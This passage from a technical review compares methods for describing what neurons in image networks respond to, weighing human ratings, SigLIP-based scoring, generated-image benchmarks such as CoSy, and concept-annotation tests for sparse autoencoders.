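With 540 ratings from real workers, the expected error was about 20% using SigLIP's prior and 25% using the fixed one. The 25% is encouraging, because the fixed prior would have missed most of the correlation for a rare concept if mistakes had been spread evenly across images. Workers probably make far fewer mistakes on images that look nothing like the description.

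An error of 20% means that a true correlation of 0.25 might typically come out as 0.20 or 0.30. That is accurate enough to compare methods over 100 neurons, where random errors partly cancel, but too rough to choose between two similar descriptions of one neuron. Using SigLIP's labels without any workers gave an error about 15% higher, in relative terms, than that of the human study.

### The main study

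The researchers used SigLIP to screen a larger group of methods and kept five for the human study. They ran these on 100 random neurons from the last hidden stage of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. They limited INVERT and Linear Explanations to one concept per neuron, like the other methods, instead of a combination. The whole study covered 1,000 pairs of neuron and description and cost $2,160.

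These are the average correlations with each prior:

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, fixed | ViT-B/16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

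Linear Explanations comes first in every column. Its lead over all four other methods is significant on both networks with SigLIP's prior, but with the fixed prior its lead over CLIP-Dissect is not significant on either network (p = 0.43 on ViT-B/16).

All of the scores are low. Even a correlation of 0.245 means that a linear prediction would explain only 6% of the variation, since that share is the square of the correlation. Rating errors lower the scores, as the difference between the priors suggests, but the neurons are also hard to describe. One of the ResNet-50 neurons responds to both trains and invertebrates, which no single concept can cover well. A few ViT-B/16 neurons were much clearer, with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to alpine ibexes and other mountain goats.

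Limiting each description to one concept makes the problem worse. In the earlier paper on Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng allowed several weighted concepts per neuron and averaged 0.377 on the same ResNet-50 layer, using SigLIP's labels. The single-concept version scored 0.241 in the new study's automated screening. Longer descriptions predict the activations better, but they need more ratings to test because workers have to rate each concept separately.

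More elaborate methods did not do better. CLIP-Dissect takes about five minutes on one graphics processor to describe all the neurons in the ResNet-50 layer, and Linear Explanations takes about an hour. The researchers estimate that Describe-and-Dissect would take 55 hours and MAIA 255.

### What happened to Describe-and-Dissect's lead

In the top-image study by Bai and colleagues, Describe-and-Dissect was far ahead of CLIP-Dissect. That lead disappears when raters label images from the whole range of activations. On ResNet-50, the two methods are practically tied with the fixed prior, at 0.101 and 0.102. With SigLIP's prior, CLIP-Dissect is ahead by 0.018, but that is less than twice the standard error of the difference if we treat the two averages as independent, so CLIP-Dissect is not clearly better on this network. It is clearly ahead only on ViT-B/16 with SigLIP's prior, and Bai and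 colleagues did not ask crowd workers about ViT-B/16.

*Beyond Top Activations* attributes the weak results of Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA partly to their focus on the highest activations, which leads to overly specific descriptions. Rating only the top images could rank a worse description above a better one. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all 2,950 bird images in the ImageNet validation set and to no others, and its ten top-activating images happen to show birds on branches. People who see only those ten would give "birds on branches" an excellent rating. But if only 600 of the bird images show branches, that description's correlation with the neuron is 0.44, compared with 1 for "bird".

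This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because CLIP-Dissect also works from the top-activating images and still did better on average. Its single words may be broader than the phrases from Describe-and-Dissect. But phrases such as "monochrome patterns" seem too broad, which also lowers the correlation. Computing precision and recall from the workers' marks could help to show whether a description is too broad or too specific.

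The researchers' other explanation is that methods built on language models vary more in quality, so some poor descriptions lower the average. The results only partly support this. Judging by the standard errors, scores on ResNet-50 with SigLIP's prior vary about as much between neurons for Describe-and-Dissect as for CLIP-Dissect. On ViT-B/16, Describe-and-Dissect's scores vary more in proportion to their average, which is lower.

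The two studies also used different layers. Bai and colleagues averaged over four, while the newer study used only the last. But Bai and colleagues report that Describe-and-Dissect's advantage was consistent across layers, and in a smaller test it was rated 4.13 in the last layer, above its average of 3.97. A weakness in that layer is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in results.

Differences between the rater populations are unlikely to be the cause either, since both studies recruited workers in the United States with the same approval requirements. But the tasks were very different. Bai and colleagues showed four descriptions side by side, where a fluent phrase may look better than a single word. Workers in the newer study saw one description at a time and had to apply it to individual images. They could easily decide whether a picture shows a zebra, but "colorful festive settings"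 is much harder to judge. Vague wording could therefore add rating errors and lower the score of a description that is roughly right.

SigLIP's prior may add to this disadvantage if the model recognises plain nouns more reliably than unusual phrases. That would fit the ResNet-50 results, where Describe-and-Dissect ties with CLIP-Dissect under the fixed prior and falls behind only when the prior comes from SigLIP.

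The language model is a more serious concern. To save money, the newer study replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo in Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers argue that this should not hurt the results, because Bai and colleagues found that an older Llama model did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But that finding is poor evidence for the replacement, because it came from the test on 26 output neurons in which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored far below its usual level.

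Another experiment suggests how large the effect may be. The researchers repeated the test that uses a description to find a neuron that can recognise a class from another dataset. Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.723 on CIFAR-100 and 0.692 on Places365, compared with 0.740 and 0.709 in its original paper. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.727 and 0.726. The drop is small and may have other causes, but it matters when two methods are this close. With its original scores, Describe-and-Dissect would have been ahead on CIFAR-100, though still behind on Places365.

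The cleanest comparison would use the same descriptions of the same neurons for both kinds of rating. If raters preferred Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions on the top ten images but not on images from the whole range, the images would have to be the reason. The narrower view of the neuron is a likely cause of the change, but the new task and the new language model may have contributed.

### The researchers' own methods

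Oikarinen and Weng created both CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, and they are two of the four people who wrote the study that ranks these methods as the top two on average. Three of the four, including Oikarinen and Weng, also worked on Describe-and-Dissect, which did poorly, so simple favouritism does not explain the ranking well, and the design of the test deserves more attention than who wrote the study.

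Oikarinen and Weng designed Linear Explanations to predict activations over the whole range, choosing concepts that minimise the squared error. With only one concept allowed, this is close to picking the concept with the highest correlation, and the study also scores the method by correlation. That advantage is legitimate if correlation measures what a user wants from a description, but the method's good result is partly due to its being designed for this kind of test.

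SigLIP's role is harder to defend because the winning version of Linear Explanations uses it to label images when choosing a concept, and the highest scores in the study use it again as the prior. If SigLIP matches a word to the same wrong images both times, the description can score well even though people would disagree with it. Oikarinen and Weng warned about this in the paper that introduced Linear Explanations, saying that different models should write and test the descriptions. The method still ranked first when SigLIP 2 replaced SigLIP as the prior, but that check is not very independent because SigLIP 2 is a newer model from the same family.

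The fixed prior avoids most of this problem, although SigLIP still helps to choose the images. Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B/16 shrinks from 0.088 to 0.008 under that prior. Linear Explanations also came first in the test with classes from other datasets, which uses neither SigLIP's prior nor the workers' ratings. It scored 0.746 on CIFAR-100, against 0.727 for CLIP-Dissect, but its lead on Places365 was only 0.001.

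## Using generated images and models as judges

A human study is affordable at $2.16 per description, but researchers have to pay for it again every time they change a method. Automatic checks avoid this repeated expense and, unlike the class-name check, work on hidden neurons. Some generate images from the description, while others use a model to look for the described thing in existing photographs.

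### Drawing the description

CoSy, the benchmark by Kopf and colleagues, compares a neuron's activations on pictures generated from its description with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. Stable Diffusion XL makes 50 pictures per description, using the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the description. The control set is usually the validation set of the network's training dataset. CoSy reports two scores: inverse AUC, which it calls AUC, and the mean activation difference, which it divides by the standard deviation of the control activations.

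Kopf and colleagues validated both scores on final-layer neurons. They took 50 neurons from each of four ImageNet networks and scored the true class name and a random one:

| Network | AUC, true name | AUC, random name | Difference, true name | Difference, random name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
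| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The separation is very clear and also stable, since the AUC for the six classes tested hardly changed across ten random seeds for the image generator. Networks might respond oddly to artificial pictures, and the class neurons did respond slightly more to generated images than to real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

However, a random class name is usually an easy wrong answer. CoSy can pass this test by telling "sea lion" from something like "toaster", even if it can't tell "sea lion" from "animal" or "sea lion on a rock", which are the kinds of mistakes description methods tend to make.

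### What the benchmark found

The main comparison covers 50 random neurons in the second-to-last layer of each network. These are the results for the four convolutional networks, with AUC first and the mean activation difference in brackets:

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.93 (3.85) | 0.93 (3.23) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 (−0.08) | 0.95 (4.98) | 0.96 (4.62) |
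| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.82 (2.52) | 0.85 (2.21) |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 (1.11) | 0.92 (3.73) | 0.94 (3.54) |

Neither INVERT nor CLIP-Dissect is clearly better here. In every row, INVERT matches or slightly beats CLIP-Dissect on AUC but does worse on the other score. Kopf and colleagues warn that AUC may favour INVERT, because INVERT chooses its descriptions by maximising AUC.

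MILAN does badly on both scores. It often returned descriptions such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. A low score can therefore mean either that the description is wrong or that the generator failed. The distinction doesn't matter much for "nothing", but "white areas" could correctly describe a neuron in an early layer.

FALCON may also have scored near chance because it had to describe neurons that it would normally skip. Its original criteria would have selected only 27 neurons in the layers tested, so Kopf and colleagues switched the criteria off to compare all the methods on random neurons, which is fair to the other methods.

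CoSy needs no human raters, but generating images for three descriptions took about 12 minutes on three graphics processors. At that rate, 1,000 descriptions would take about 67 hours.

### Why the score favours narrow descriptions

Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to every cat and to nothing else, and 250 of the 50,000 control photographs show cats. A method describes it as "black cat". All 50 generated images of black cats activate the neuron more than the 49,750 control images without a cat do, so the AUC is at least 0.995. The correct description, "cat", gets the same score. If 50 of the control cats are black, the correlation over the control images is 0.45 for "black cat" and 1 for "cat".

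CoSy misses the error because nobody has checked which control photographs fit the description. It counts the other 200 cats as images without the concept, and they are too few to change the score much, as in the missing-labels test.

A description that is too narrow can score higher than the correct one. If a neuron for cats activates somewhat more on black cats than on other cats, "black cat" gets a higher mean activation difference than "cat". In an early layer, "strawberry" could score very well for a neuron that responds to red.

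Generated images are better for catching descriptions that are too broad. If the generator draws bears and flamingos for "animal", the imaginary pet neuron will not respond to them, and the score will fall. But this works only if the generator draws a variety of animals. Kopf and colleagues generated pictures for "ladybug", "pug" and every broader category above them, up to "entity", and found that the pictures for broader terms were no more varied. If "animal" mostly produces dogs, the pet neuron will respond to nearly all of them, and the score will stay high even though the description is too broad.

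Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a metric that ignores missing labels is the right choice when labels are this incomplete, but they object to relying on it alone. They suggest pairing it with a check that has the opposite weakness. For example, one could measure recall by having raters judge the top-activating images, and measure precision with generated images. Huang and colleagues did something similar for language models, using a model instead of raters, and combined recall and precision into an F1 score. Another option is to have a model label every image, generated or not, for the described concept.

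### LINE's scores

LINE, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, searches for descriptions much as CoSy tests them. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that suit the neuron and five random ones. It scores each concept by the neuron's average activation on five images from Stable Diffusion XL. After ten proposals from a language model and a final attempt at a summary, LINE returns the concept with the highest score.

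It would be surprising if a method like this did badly on CoSy, which uses the same image generator and also rewards high activations on generated pictures. Zaigrajew and colleagues recognise the problem. They therefore ran LINE with another generator, FLUX, and also computed correlations using SigLIP's labels on real photographs. These are averages over six networks, with 100 neurons each:

| Method | CoSy AUC | Correlation |
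|---|---|---|
| LINE, three concepts | 0.96 | 0.072 |
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE with FLUX | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| LINE, starting class names only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| INVERT, three concepts | 0.88 | 0.051 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

Switching LINE's generator from Stable Diffusion XL to FLUX lowers its AUC by only 0.02, so sharing a generator with CoSy explains little of LINE's lead. But LINE still chooses the concept whose generated images activate the neuron most, and CoSy gives such concepts high scores, so the evaluation may still favor LINE.

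The version without the search, which takes the best of the ten starting class names, is more informative. Adding the search raises AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047, so most of the gain on generated images doesn't carry over to real photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues themselves suggest that a different scoring rule inside LINE might give better descriptions in practice.

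LINE has the highest overall correlation of the four methods when each gives a single description, but its lead over Describe-and-Dissect is doubtful. Describe-and-Dissect did very poorly on the two transformers, where a bug in its code affected the results. On the four convolutional networks, Describe-and-Dissect averages 0.058 and LINE averages 0.056. LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect and INVERT is more convincing because it appears on all six networks under both measures.

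The versions with three concepts show that CoSy barely penalizes an incomplete description. Joining LINE's three best concepts raises its correlation by about half, so the extra concepts clearly describe something the neuron does, but CoSy's AUC rises by only 0.01. INVERT with three concepts also has a higher correlation than ordinary LINE, although its AUC is much lower.

A search for the highest activation can miss part of what a neuron responds to, as it did for one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. Among the starting class names, "pool table" scored 0.88 and "dumbbell" 0.72. In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored highest at 1.46. That is probably a good description of the neuron's strongest response, but it doesn't explain its response to pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE can describe one role of a polysemantic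 neuron and miss the others.

### Letting a model label every photograph

SigLIP's estimates can also replace the raters' concept labels for every image in the probing dataset. The score is again their correlation with the neuron's activations. Because every image has an estimate, a description can lose points for being too broad ("animal") or too narrow ("black cat").

*Beyond Top Activations* gives the results for all the methods that its authors screened before the human study, with one concept per neuron:

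| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP version | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| Linear Explanations, label version | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |

When SigLIP's estimates served as the prior for combining the human ratings, the human study gave its five methods the same order as SigLIP on ViT-B/16, and on ResNet-50 only CLIP-Dissect and INVERT changed places. Some of this agreement comes from the prior, which pulls the human scores towards SigLIP's. With the fixed prior, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect still came first and second on both networks, but the order of the other three was reversed on ViT-B/16. SigLIP therefore seems reliable for finding the best methods but less reliable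 for ranking the rest.

Accuracy on individual neurons is harder to judge. SigLIP's error is about 15% higher than the human study's, a small loss in accuracy for not needing raters. But that figure comes from the ten neurons matched with ImageNet classes and categories, which SigLIP recognises well. Nobody has shown that the gap stays at 15% for descriptions such as "colorful festive settings" or for medical scans.

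### When the same model writes and grades

A model that grades descriptions can share mistakes with the model that wrote them. Oikarinen and colleagues describe two versions of Linear Explanations that give some idea of the effect. One chooses concepts using SigLIP's labels, the other uses the dataset's own labels, and SigLIP grades both. On ResNet-50, the SigLIP version scores well above every other method, but the dataset-label version scores below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. On ViT-B/16, both versions score far above the other methods. Shared mistakes could explain some of the difference on ResNet-50, but so could vocabulary, because the dataset-label version can only choose from the dataset's classes and categories. Separating these two effects would require running both versions with the same list of concepts.

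Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, went further and used GPT-4.1 both to write the descriptions and to judge them. They worked mostly with features from sparse autoencoders, on computer-generated faces, slides of human tissue and satellite photographs. GPT-4.1 saw images that activated a feature, usually alongside others that did not, and wrote a description. It then judged whether the description fitted each of up to 100 active and 100 inactive images that it had not seen before. The score is the F1 of these judgements.

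Meissen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade descriptions written by Qwen3-VL, a smaller open model. On the faces, GPT-4.1's own descriptions scored 65.9% and Qwen3-VL's scored 66.9% when the inactive example images were chosen at random. With specially generated examples, GPT-4.1's scored 67.2% and Qwen3-VL's scored 64.7%. GPT-4.1 therefore showed no consistent preference for its own descriptions. However, the two models may well misread some images in the same way, and this result does not rule that out.

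A test with known answers is more reassuring. Meissen and colleagues trained simple detectors to read facial attributes, such as glasses, from a network's internal activations, and had GPT-4.1 describe what each detector responds to. The generated descriptions scored 85.2%, and the true attribute names scored 88.2%. The true names fell short of 100% partly because the detectors make errors. GPT-4.1 thus recovered most attributes, and it didn't grade its own descriptions above the true names.

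This kind of score is easy to misread because it uses equal numbers of active and inactive images. Suppose a sea lion neuron has the description "animal", and 40% of the other photographs show animals. With 100 active and 100 inactive images, all 100 sea lions and about 40 other images fit the description, for an F1 of 0.83. In a validation set with 50 sea lions among 50,000 images, about 20,000 images fit, and the F1 is 0.005. A balanced sample needs few images and works well for common concepts, but for rare ones it hides most of the error in a broad description.

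Meissen and colleagues also used the score to test which images a description method should start from. On the tissue slides, descriptions based on the most strongly activating images scored 63.6%, while the best alternative, a random sample from the upper 60% of active images, scored 69.9%. On the satellite photographs, the most strongly activating images scored 65.0%, and a sample from the upper half scored 71.2%. One feature responded to weakly stained tissue but was most active on empty slides, so looking only at its top-activating images would be misleading. On the artificial faces, which contain few such outliers, the top-activating images did nearly as well as any alternative.

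### Known answers beyond the class neurons

Scores on hidden neurons are harder to trust because researchers don't know what those neurons respond to. Shaham and colleagues, who created MAIA, therefore built artificial neurons. Each is an object detector whose activation is its confidence that the image satisfies a written rule. Some respond to a single thing, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two unrelated things, or to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog only when there is a leash.

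These rules test for two mistakes that class neurons rarely reveal. A description is too narrow if it names only one of two unrelated things, and too broad if it leaves out the leash. MAIA's descriptions of the artificial neurons were about as good as those of human experts. But an artificial neuron follows its rule much more closely than a real neuron matches any description, and the detector's mistakes also affect its activations. Failing this test is therefore more informative than passing it, as with class neurons.

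Another approach is to search a real network for units that match something people have already labelled. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for sparse autoencoders trained on the internal activations of CLIP and DINOv2. It counts a feature as active on an image if its activation is above zero, then compares where the feature is active with human labels for attributes, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. The simplest version pairs each attribute with the feature that has the highest F1 score.

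One feature is often not enough, because an autoencoder may divide an attribute among several. The procedure starts with the best feature, removes the labelled images that it covers, and finds the feature that best fits the rest. It counts the attribute as present if any chosen feature is active, and stops when adding another no longer improves the F1. This consistently beat using a single feature, but it doesn't work for attributes that require several features to be active together. If one feature responds to stripes and another to bellies, the procedure would count an image with either as a "striped belly".

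A large autoencoder will match some attributes by luck because it has so many features. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder with random weights. The same correction would help with neuron descriptions, because a long concept set also gives a method more chances to find an accidental match.

A feature that matches an attribute well may be responding to something that often appears with it, such as a feeder next to a hummingbird. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of artificial images that differ in one attribute, for example a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. In the second image, the features matched to "striped belly" should switch on and those matched to "plain belly" should switch off. Larger autoencoders matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes, so choosing a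 size by F1 alone would have led to the wrong choice.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tried a related test on real photographs, using an editing model to remove the object that LINE had named. When the model removed a volcano or a steam train, the corresponding neuron's activation dropped almost to zero. In other cases the editing model left part of the object behind or changed something else, so a person had to inspect the results.

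Klotz and colleagues evaluate autoencoders, but their matched features could also be used to test description methods. A researcher could run a method on the features that respond correctly to the paired images and compare its descriptions with the attribute names. These names would be less certain answers than class names, since the best match among the labelled attributes may miss part of what a feature does. But they would cover patterns and parts of objects, which ImageNet's class names mostly leave out.
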